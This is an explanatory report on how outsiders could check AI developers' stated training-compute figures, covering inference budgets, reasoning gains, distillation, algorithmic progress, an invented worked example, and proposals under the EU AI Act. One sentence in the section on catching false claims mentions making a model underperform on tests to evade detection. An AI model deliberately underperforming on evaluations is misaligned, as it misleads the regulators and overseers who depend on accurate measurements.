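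The argument uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. For people, a task twice as long costs twice as much. Greenblatt expects AI costs to grow at a similar rate until the model approaches the limit of its ability, where extra spending helps little. A more capable model can take on longer tasks before it reaches that limit.

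Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $3 each, and a newer one completes four-hour tasks for $12 each. The cost per task has quadrupled, but both models cost 3% as much as the person. By Greenblatt's measure, the newer model is more capable and hasn't needed any inference scaling.

Greenblatt illustrated the argument with made-up data. A later analysis, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, tested it on results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons. For each model, it took successful attempts at tasks close to the model's time horizon and divided the inference cost by the human cost. This ratio was roughly 3% for recent leading models and showed no upward trend. Limiting spending to as little as 1/32 of human cost barely slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

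Ord had raised the opposite possibility, that costs might be growing faster than time horizons. He estimated hourly costs by dividing the budget a model needed to approach its best time horizon by the length of that horizon. According to the later analysis, however, this budget also has to pay for tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 by Ord's method, but its median cost on successful tasks of one to two hours was $1.29.

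The objection is convincing for typical successful tasks. But the 3% figure leaves out failed attempts, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length. With failures included, the share was higher for some reasoning models but still showed no upward trend. The costs are also estimates based on total token counts, because the split between input and output tokens was unknown.

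In a compute check, Greenblatt's argument is most useful for setting budgets across tasks of different sizes. A cap of 20,000 tokens may be generous for a five-minute question and far too low for an eight-hour task. A cap of 2,000 tokens per minute of human work would allow 10,000 tokens for the question and 960,000 for the longer task. When two models attempt the same task, however, the cost of having a human do it is the same for both. Limiting each model to the same share of that cost therefore only limits them to the same amount of money, and prices are a poor guide to computation.

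METR has proposed a related measure, the "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…*, it measures in dollars how cost-effective AI agents are. It too measures economic value, so it would be little help in estimating FLOP.

### Why one budget is not enough

Two models that score about the same with a small inference budget can score very differently with a large one. McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Every model used the same software and token limits, and the limits were often far higher than usual.

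| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

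On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier as the budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A comparison at the usual budget would therefore have understated the difference between generations. The result is rough because the test had only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations over a wide range of matched budgets, which gives an examiner a curve for each generation instead of a single score.

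Models could submit up to 999 answers, and a task usually counted as solved if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 8.3 points without that feedback. Some of the gain therefore came from having more chances to find the right answer. A compute check should give both models the same number of submissions and tokens.

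Newer models did better at matched budgets, but this doesn't show that they had more training compute. Kourabi and Patel reported that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. If that includes GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their gains came from reinforcement learning and other late training, without a new pretraining run.

### The Capabilities Index uses the opposite rule

Epoch AI doesn't equalise inference budgets across models in its Capabilities Index. If it has results for a model at several effort settings, it keeps the highest score on each benchmark. A model could therefore enter the index with its high-effort score in maths and its medium-effort score in coding.

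This suits the index's purpose of showing the upper end of each model's abilities. But it means GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 on the index includes the benefit of longer reasoning. The same problem affects the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, in which GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 4. An examiner can't convert these differences into training compute without knowing how many tokens each model used.

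Keeping the best result also adds a small statistical bias. If effort made no difference to a model's score, and each test had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three results would be about 1.7 points too high on average. A model with only one setting would not get this advantage.

### Ord's comparison at equal tokens

Ord used an equal-token comparison to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer reasoning. He compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model that he assumed Anthropic had built on it. The method has three steps:

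1. Plot the scores of 3.7 Sonnet against the logarithm of its output tokens and draw a straight line through them.
2. Find the line's height at the number of tokens that 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between that height and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain at equal tokens.
3. Attribute the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

The gains in the table are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
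|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

At Denain's rate of 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the full 24-point gain on GPQA Diamond would imply a 100-fold increase, while the 9-point gain at equal tokens would imply only a 5.6-fold increase. Ho and Berg thought the actual increase was probably less than 20%, so comparing the models at equal tokens makes the estimate much better, but it is still several times too high.

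In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg had attributed only about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. One reason their estimate differs from Ord's is that they measured compute-equivalent gain, in which contributions multiply, while Ord added percentage points. If a tenfold gain were split evenly, training and longer reasoning would each contribute a factor of about 3.2.

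The other reason for the disagreement is that Ho and Berg treated the whole gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as a training effect. Even in that mode, 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. On MATH Level 5, Ord's line rises by about 19 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the extra tokens would be worth 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training would raise training's share of the improvement from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which explains most of the disagreement on that benchmark.

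Ord's evidence comes from only one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that 3.5 Sonnet was the base model. If the real base model was already better than 3.5 Sonnet, the gain from reasoning training would be even smaller. The straight lines are also a simplification, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ord says that with S-shaped curves, more of the gain would still come from longer reasoning.

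Ord could compare the models only at 3.5 Sonnet's short output length, but reasoning training also taught 3.7 Sonnet to use up to 30 times as many tokens productively. If 3.5 Sonnet had gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, the gap on MATH Level 5 at that budget would have been 34 points instead of 6. The result of an equal-token comparison therefore depends heavily on the number of tokens, and an examiner who wants to limit the effect of reasoning training should include a small budget.

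### Do scores follow training compute across many models?

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues looked for a relationship across open models, combining about 5,000 existing results with tests of another 2,400 models. Developers had trained most of these models further after pretraining.

They estimated a capability boundary for each benchmark, meaning the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. The boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

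q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting method penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which places the curve near the top of the data. The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked whether about 98% of the next period's models fell below it.

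| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Some early change |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 (competition maths) | 53.9% | Rising |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% | Stable |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is encouraging for compute checks, but a flat line that ignored compute also came close. Across all six benchmarks, its average error was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve. A curve can therefore have the right share of models below it without giving a precise estimate of any model's compute.

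The leaderboard also covered far fewer independent pretraining runs than models. Developers had built 633 of the models on Llama 3 8B alone, and those 633 all share one pretraining figure.

The study doesn't compare models at equal inference budgets either. The researchers tested some of the models themselves, using the same software as the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They don't report a limit on output length or say whether they turned on the models' thinking modes. Some of the newer models, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, can reason at length, so differences in token use could have affected the results.

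The problem is clearest in maths. Between the beginning and end of the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Size isn't the same as training compute, and some of the later models may have trained on more data, but the change in maths is so large that old maths scores are useless for judging a new model's training compute.

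Results for leading models, many of them closed, show the same pattern. GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with training compute. Scores did not rise clearly on MATH Level 5 and mock AIME, the two benchmarks where Ord attributed the largest share of the gain to longer reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, models were already close to the boundary after pretraining, so later training had added little. A compute check should therefore give more weight to knowledge and science benchmarks than to maths benchmarks.

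Even a good boundary gives only a one-sided test. If a developer reports 10²⁴ FLOP and its model scores 60% on GPQA, far above the 42.4% boundary, the reported figure may be too low. An examiner could infer very little from a score of 35%, because most models with accurately reported compute also fall below the boundary, so the test can't reliably detect an overstated figure. Zhang and colleagues also measure only pretraining compute, so a large reinforcement learning run could put a model above the boundary even if its reported figure is accurate.

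### Shorter reasoning and distillation

An equal token budget favours models that have learned to give shorter responses. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, reinforcement learning made responses 4.2 times shorter while barely changing the score. If a model's score rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, that reduction would add about 12.5 points at a fixed budget on the rising part of the curve. If the score also rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, an examiner would mistake this gain for the effect of 11 times as much training compute.

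Raising the budget until both curves flatten would remove most of this effect. But a large budget also gives a model the full benefit of any reasoning training it received, so an examiner needs results at both small and large budgets. Token efficiency also varies between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve in four of six benchmarks, but not in FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

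Distillation is harder to correct for, because it can raise a small model's score at every budget. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the compute. An examiner who assumed ordinary training would have overestimated DistilBERT's compute by a factor of about 30. DistilBERT is an old and unusually simple case, and there is no equally clear figure for today's leading models.

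Developers with little compute have a strong reason to use distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In its response to Ord, Epoch AI cites distillation as one way for smaller models to match older, larger ones. A distilled model's low training-compute figure can be lawful under the EU rules.

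Turning off reasoning doesn't remove the effect of reasoning training on scores. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek trained V3, a model without extended reasoning, partly on outputs from an early version of its R1 reasoning model. V3's score therefore reflects some skills that came from a reasoning model.

### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same training compute, so a newer model may do better at an equal inference budget without using more training compute. Estimates of this progress vary widely.

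A 2024 study led by Ho found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for that figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar range, with efficiency improving by a factor of 2 to 6 a year, and says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. The efficiency gains that an examiner has to correct for may therefore be nearly as large as the growth in compute they want to detect.

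MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any model before them. The median rate was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What it covers |
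|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | Pretraining from 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparisons | 10 times (2 to 400) | Later models that match earlier ones |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | A best guess for all training |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | The least compute needed at each level of ability, 2023 to 2025 |

The highest estimates are especially hard to use in an equal-budget comparison. MIRI's figures include distilled models. They also use reasoning models' scores at their highest effort settings, so they count some of the benefit of longer reasoning as better training. If an examiner has already equalised token use, applying the full 60-fold correction would remove that benefit twice.

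Researchers also disagree about where the progress comes from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gain depends on scale. Epoch AI reports that in the study, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. This makes a compute check partly circular, because choosing the right efficiency correction requires some idea of how much compute the developer used. The study's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to current models requires a very long extrapolation.

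*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core training method have been modest since the Transformer, and that better data matter a great deal. One example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost about $73 to train, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, or roughly 600 times less. The article suggests this breakdown:

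600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of hardware) × 8 (better data)

Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP, so nanochat would have needed about 40 times less training compute, or a factor of 1.7 a year over seven years. The breakdown is a guess, but it shows why a fall in training cost isn't the same as a fall in training compute.

The simplest way to limit all this uncertainty is to compare models released close together. The next table shows how far better algorithms and data could distort an estimate of training compute:

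| Time between releases | Progress of 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 7.7 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 10 times | 60 times |

A release date only roughly indicates when a model was trained, and two developers may use different methods even in the same month. The table therefore shows only the effect of time.

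### Hidden computation and contaminated tests

Models can also use different amounts of computation to produce the same number of tokens. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, but a developer could design one that runs its layers several times before producing a token. With four passes through every layer, the model would do about four times as much computation per token, and the token count would stay the same. Comparing models at equal token counts would misattribute any gain from that extra inference compute to better training.

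A model can also learn to solve a problem without writing out the steps. In an ordinary model, this doesn't add computation per token, so the improvement comes from training. But it may come from a small amount of late training on the right examples, so it isn't necessarily a sign of more pretraining.

Contamination can also distort the comparison, because a model trained on the test questions or their answers may need very few tokens to answer correctly. It would then look especially good on a small budget, where an examiner hopes to see the effect of training most clearly.

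Contamination or training aimed at particular benchmarks could raise scores a lot. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of Llama 3.2 1B, named "Benchmaxx", that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate why, but either cause would explain the gap.

They also tested leading models for signs that the 2025 AIME questions had leaked into training data. They used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its AIME score, then checked whether models released after the AIME questions became public did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the difference was positive but small, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is only weak evidence against contamination, because the test could have missed modest contamination or contamination that raised scores on both benchmarks.

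### Which comparisons hold up?

Comparing two models at an equal token budget gives the best evidence about training compute when they come from the same family, use the same tokenizer and were released at about the same time. The developer is then more likely to have used similar data and methods for both, which leaves fewer explanations other than training compute for a difference in performance.

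| Comparison at equal token budgets | What could still mislead |
|---|---|
| Two sizes in one family, released together | Distillation from the larger model to the smaller one |
| Successive versions in one family | Better data, more reinforcement learning, shorter reasoning or a new base model |
| Models from different developers, released together | Different data, methods, tokenizers and amounts of distillation |
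| Models from different developers, released a year apart | All of these, plus an efficiency gain of anywhere from 3 to 60 times |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are close to an ideal pair for this comparison, and their training compute differs by a factor of roughly nine. On SciCode, the larger model gains more from extra tokens, so the gap between their scores widens as the budget grows, and no single budget gives the correct ratio of nine.

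Differences between tokenizers are a smaller problem. If one tokenizer produces 25% more tokens from the same text, its model can write 20% less text within a fixed token budget. If the model's score rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens, this would lower the score by about 2 points.

Comparisons between different developers' models released a year or more apart fail most clearly, especially in maths. Rankings that keep each model's best score are also unsuitable, because they mix the effects of training with those of different amounts of reasoning. Comparing models at equal spending instead of equal tokens would add differences in pricing.

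Even the best comparison gives only a ratio. If an examiner finds that one model probably had five times as much training compute as another, they still need a reliable figure for one model to work out the other's. Many developers of open models publish the parameter counts and training token counts needed to calculate that figure. For closed models, the examiner may have to rely on another estimate, and any error in that estimate makes the result wrong by the same factor.

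## How would a stated training-compute figure be checked in practice?

Suppose a company releases a closed reasoning model, Model X, and says that training it took 10²⁴ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. An examiner with an ordinary customer account wants to know whether that figure is plausible. All the figures for Model X and the reference models below are invented.

### Measuring Model X

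The examiner runs Model X on 200 hard science questions three times at each effort setting. The requests are otherwise identical, and the output cap is high enough that no answer reaches it. Model X costs $10 per million output tokens, and the questions are so short that their input cost is negligible.

| Effort | Average output tokens per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | $0.01 | 58% |
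| Medium | 3,000 | $0.03 | 64% |
| High | 10,000 | $0.10 | 69% |
| Max | 25,000 | $0.25 | 70% |

The whole test costs $234. Cost rises in proportion to tokens, so there are no hidden tool fees or changes in service level, and the examiner can use token counts instead of cost. The curve flattens at about 10,000 tokens.

The next step is to test models whose training compute is public. The examiner picks four open reasoning models released within three months of Model X and adjusts their reasoning until each averages about 1,000 tokens per question, to match Model X at low effort.

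| Reference model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score at about 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10²⁴ | 46% |
| B | 3 × 10²⁴ | 52% |
| C | 1 × 10²⁵ | 58% |
| D | 4 × 10²⁵ | 65% |

A straight line through these data points rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On that line, Model X's 58% corresponds to 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the stated figure.

A comparison at a single token budget can mislead, so the examiner repeats it at 10,000 tokens, where C scores 66% and D scores 73%. Model X scores 69%, between the two, which implies about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the first result.

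An examiner who had only the company's advertised score of 70%, measured at max effort, would need a cruder method. A score of 70% corresponds to about 10²⁶ FLOP on the 1,000-token line. Dividing that by 10, the central estimate of the gain from reasoning, gives 10²⁵ FLOP again, but with a larger error.

### Carrying the errors through

In this calculation, ±10× means that the true value is within a factor of 10 either way, with 90% confidence. The inputs are assumptions:

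- **Benchmark fit, ±10×.** This is the width of Epoch AI's "Likely" label. It is wider than the factor of 5 from Epoch's cross-validation because the examiner has one benchmark and four reference models, and doesn't know how efficiently the company trains. Having only 200 questions could by itself shift the score by about 6 points, or a factor of 3 in compute.
- **Gain from reasoning, ±10×.** Ho and Berg's estimates ran from about 1 to 100.
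- **Gain from reasoning at matched budgets, ±3×.** This is a guess at what remains when the models use the same number of tokens.

If two errors are independent, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total error = 10^√((log₁₀ a)² + (log₁₀ b)²)

With a = b = 10, the total is 10^√2, or about 26. With a = 10 and b = 3, it is about 13.

| Method | Central estimate (FLOP) | Total error | 90% range (FLOP) |
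|---|---|---|---|
| Max-effort score, divided by 10 | 10²⁵ | ±26× | 3.9 × 10²³ to 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Matched budgets | 10²⁵ | ±13× | 7.8 × 10²³ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Matching budgets cuts the reasoning error by more than a factor of 3 but only halves the total error, because the benchmark error is then much larger than the reasoning error. Even perfect matching would leave a total error of ±10×.

The ±3× range may be too narrow. When Ord compared two Claude models at equal tokens, the gap still implied almost five times too much training compute. Using reference models that have also had reasoning training should remove part of that bias. The errors may also be correlated, since good training data could make a model both more efficient to train and better at reasoning. If the errors always moved together, they would multiply, giving ±100× without matching and ±30× with it.

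### The size estimate and the verdict

Suppose Model X's price and speed suggest 50 billion active parameters, within a factor of 3. That is a generous assumption, given how badly such estimates can disagree. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the company's figure implies:

10²⁴ / (6 × 50 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 trillion training tokens

Allowing for the error in the model-size estimate, the company's figure implies 1.1 to 10 trillion training tokens. The benchmark estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would need ten times as many, or 11 to 100 trillion. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 16 trillion, so the training set implied by the company's figure is small by recent standards but not impossible.

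The examiner concludes that Model X's training compute was probably between 8 × 10²³ and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The stated 10²⁴ is within that range, so the test doesn't refute the claim, but it is close enough to the bottom to give the examiner a reason to ask how many tokens the company trained on. The test also can't show whether Model X passed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because the central estimate is at that threshold.

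This verdict depends on the billed token counts being accurate. If the company had reported three times as many tokens as Model X really generated, the low-effort score would have come from about 333 tokens. Assuming the reference models gain 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, they would score about 6 points lower with that many, and the implied training compute would rise to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

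### Which false claims would the check catch?

Suppose the examiner challenges a figure only when it falls outside the 90% range. You might expect a ±13× check to catch every figure that is wrong by more than a factor of 13. In fact it would catch a 13-fold error only half the time, because the estimate itself is as likely to be too low as too high. If the errors follow a normal distribution on a log scale, the chances of catching an understated figure are:

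| True compute ÷ stated compute | Caught with ±26× | Caught with ±13× |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest figure, false alarm) | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |
| 10 | 31% | 44% |
| 30 | 53% | 71% |
| 100 | 75% | 91% |

The check catches 95% of false claims only when they are wrong by a factor of at least about 160 with matched budgets, or 670 without. These thresholds are the square of the check's error.

The understated figures that matter most to a regulator are likely to be much closer to the truth than that. A company that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could stay below the EU threshold by reporting 9 × 10²⁴. The matched check would catch this understatement about one time in five. The company could improve its chances of avoiding detection by making the model underperform on tests or by overcounting reasoning tokens.

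The check would also wrongly flag some honest companies. If distillation made a model look as if it had used 30 times its real training compute, as DistilBERT's results would suggest, a check with a ±13× margin would usually flag a truthful figure.

An overstated figure is in principle as likely to be caught as an understated one, but a company can easily defend it by saying that the training run went badly. An outsider can't distinguish wasted compute from compute that was never used. Distillation and unusually good data also raise a model's score, which makes an inflated figure look more reasonable.

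The size estimate can help catch extreme exaggeration, because it shows how much training text the claim would require. But the test would fail if the company attributed most of the compute to reinforcement learning, because the rule counts only pretraining tokens.

### A real claim from Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

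This claim is harder to test than the one about Model X because it gives only an upper limit and doesn't name the models. An examiner whose check is accurate to within a factor of 13 would need a central estimate above 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to refute it for one model. To refute the whole claim, they would have to do this for at least half of the year's releases.

McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is true, a check that used competitors' models as references would overestimate Claude's compute, so a high estimate would be weak evidence against Anthropic's stated figure.

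Like companies that publish such figures usually do, Anthropic has an interest in the policy debate. It has argued since June for a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and low figures for capable models support its case that a 10²⁶ threshold misses too many of them. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so the company isn't simply trying to avoid regulation.

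### Which disclosures would help?

| Disclosure | What it would make more certain | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at several stated budgets | The gain from reasoning | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Average tokens per task | The gain from reasoning | Partly, from bills and response times |
| Access to a version with reasoning off | The gain from reasoning | Yes |
| Active parameters | The size estimate | Roughly, from price and speed |
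| Reinforcement-learning compute | The choice of reference models, and the split between pretraining and later training | No |

Published scores and token counts would mainly help people who can't afford to run their own tests. An examiner with an account can already measure both, as in the example. For anyone who relies on the company's results, publishing them would narrow the uncertainty from ±26× to ±13×.

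Access to a version with reasoning off would let examiners compare a new model with older ones that never reasoned. If this cut the reasoning error to ±2×, the total error would still be ±11×. The comparison could also be biased, because a model trained to reason may do unusually badly with reasoning off. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored slightly below Llama 4 Maverick.

Reducing the benchmark error would help more. If the company disclosed its reinforcement-learning compute, the examiner might find reference models with a similar mix of training. If that cut the benchmark error to ±5×, the total error with matched budgets would fall to ±7×. Both improvements are guesses.

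Disclosing the number of active parameters wouldn't narrow the benchmark estimate, but it would make the company's claim more specific. If Model X had exactly 50 billion active parameters, the claim would imply at most 3.3 trillion pretraining tokens. If the company also published its token count and reinforcement-learning compute, anyone could calculate the total training compute.

A company that lies about its training compute may also lie about these numbers, but having several helps because they must agree with one another and with what customers can measure. For example, a company that halved its stated parameter count to make its compute look smaller would also have to explain why the model ran more slowly than its stated size would suggest.

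### Proposals to report inference budgets

At ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposed three additions to the code of practice under the EU's AI Act:

1. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call. Signed interface specifications and logs would let auditors verify it.
2. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget, using a benchmark designed for several budgets.
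3. For high-risk uses, they would keep the full reasoning text and show it to auditors on request.

Caparelli Piochi argues that none of this needs a research breakthrough. One motivating case is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, well below the EU threshold.

These proposals are about safety and would only partly help to check a compute figure. A maximum budget doesn't show how many tokens the model normally uses. In the example, Model X used 25,000 tokens at max effort, but the comparison depended on its score at 1,000 tokens. A useful rule would also require results at small budgets, with the average number of tokens spent at each budget.

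A limit per call is also a poor guide to how much compute an agent uses, since an agent may make hundreds of calls on one task. Caparelli Piochi warns that combined inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model, but this is possible only across a very large number of tasks. If Model X made 300 calls of 25,000 tokens each, generating those tokens would take about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and 1.3 million such tasks would be needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

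Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that the proposals don't cover distillation, which would need separate disclosure of where a model's abilities came from. Developers of open models can't control how much inference compute their users apply, so they would have to put the information in the model's documentation.

A single maximum budget may also be the wrong target. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest testing what a person with particular resources could get from a model in a given time. They count inference, tools and access to restricted data among the "non-model gains", which are improvements that don't come from a better base model. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An examiner estimating training compute should therefore hold tools constant as well as tokens.

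### Ord's analysis of compute thresholds

Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* relies on earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, which suggests that ten times more inference compute is worth about 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10²⁵, could therefore perform like one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP if it used 100 times more inference compute.

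Ord separates this case from one in which developers use the extra inference during training. OpenAI reportedly used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. Compute used this way can count towards the training total, at least under the EU's guidance, if the synthetic data isn't public. But it needn't make the finished model larger or slower, so an outsider would struggle to detect it.

One objection is that the base model may still be the main limit on what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues consider this and conclude that rules for individual models remain useful but need support from other kinds of oversight. Ord also wrote in October 2025, when larger pretraining runs seemed to bring only modest benefits. Figures OpenAI published a year later show pretraining improving much faster again.

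### Would perplexity avoid the problem of reasoning length?

Those figures measure perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and q(tᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and lower values of either are better.

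In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare developers. He wanted developers to agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and to cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

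Longer reasoning can't improve perplexity, because developers measure it on the base model, which predicts a fixed text without reasoning. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Kaplan's essay. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
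| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which supports reports that OpenAI built all three on one base model. The two Claude models also have matching losses, which makes Ord's assumption that their base models were equally good more plausible.

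The table also illustrates Kaplan's first objection, that loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. But the capability scores also include the benefit of longer reasoning, and comparing models with equal loss can't separate that benefit from the effect of reinforcement learning.

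Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity doesn't measure. Among 19 open reasoning models, the base model's log-perplexity and the release date together explained 90% of the variation in capability scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved.

### From perplexity to training compute

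Replacing the benchmark score with a shared perplexity measure would remove the error that reasoning introduces. If the curve relating loss to compute had the same ±10× error as the benchmark fit, the total error would fall only from ±13× to ±10×. The estimate would also cover only pretraining, so the examiner would still have to add an unknown amount of compute for reinforcement learning.

The relationship between loss and compute may be changing quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before that. Training compute could have grown faster, or OpenAI could have improved its data and methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan, at Anthropic, says algorithmic progress has been so rapid that training compute is now a much poorer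 guide to capability than loss is. Loss is the better guide because it reflects better methods as well as more compute, so an examiner who used an old curve to estimate compute from loss would mistake better methods for more compute.

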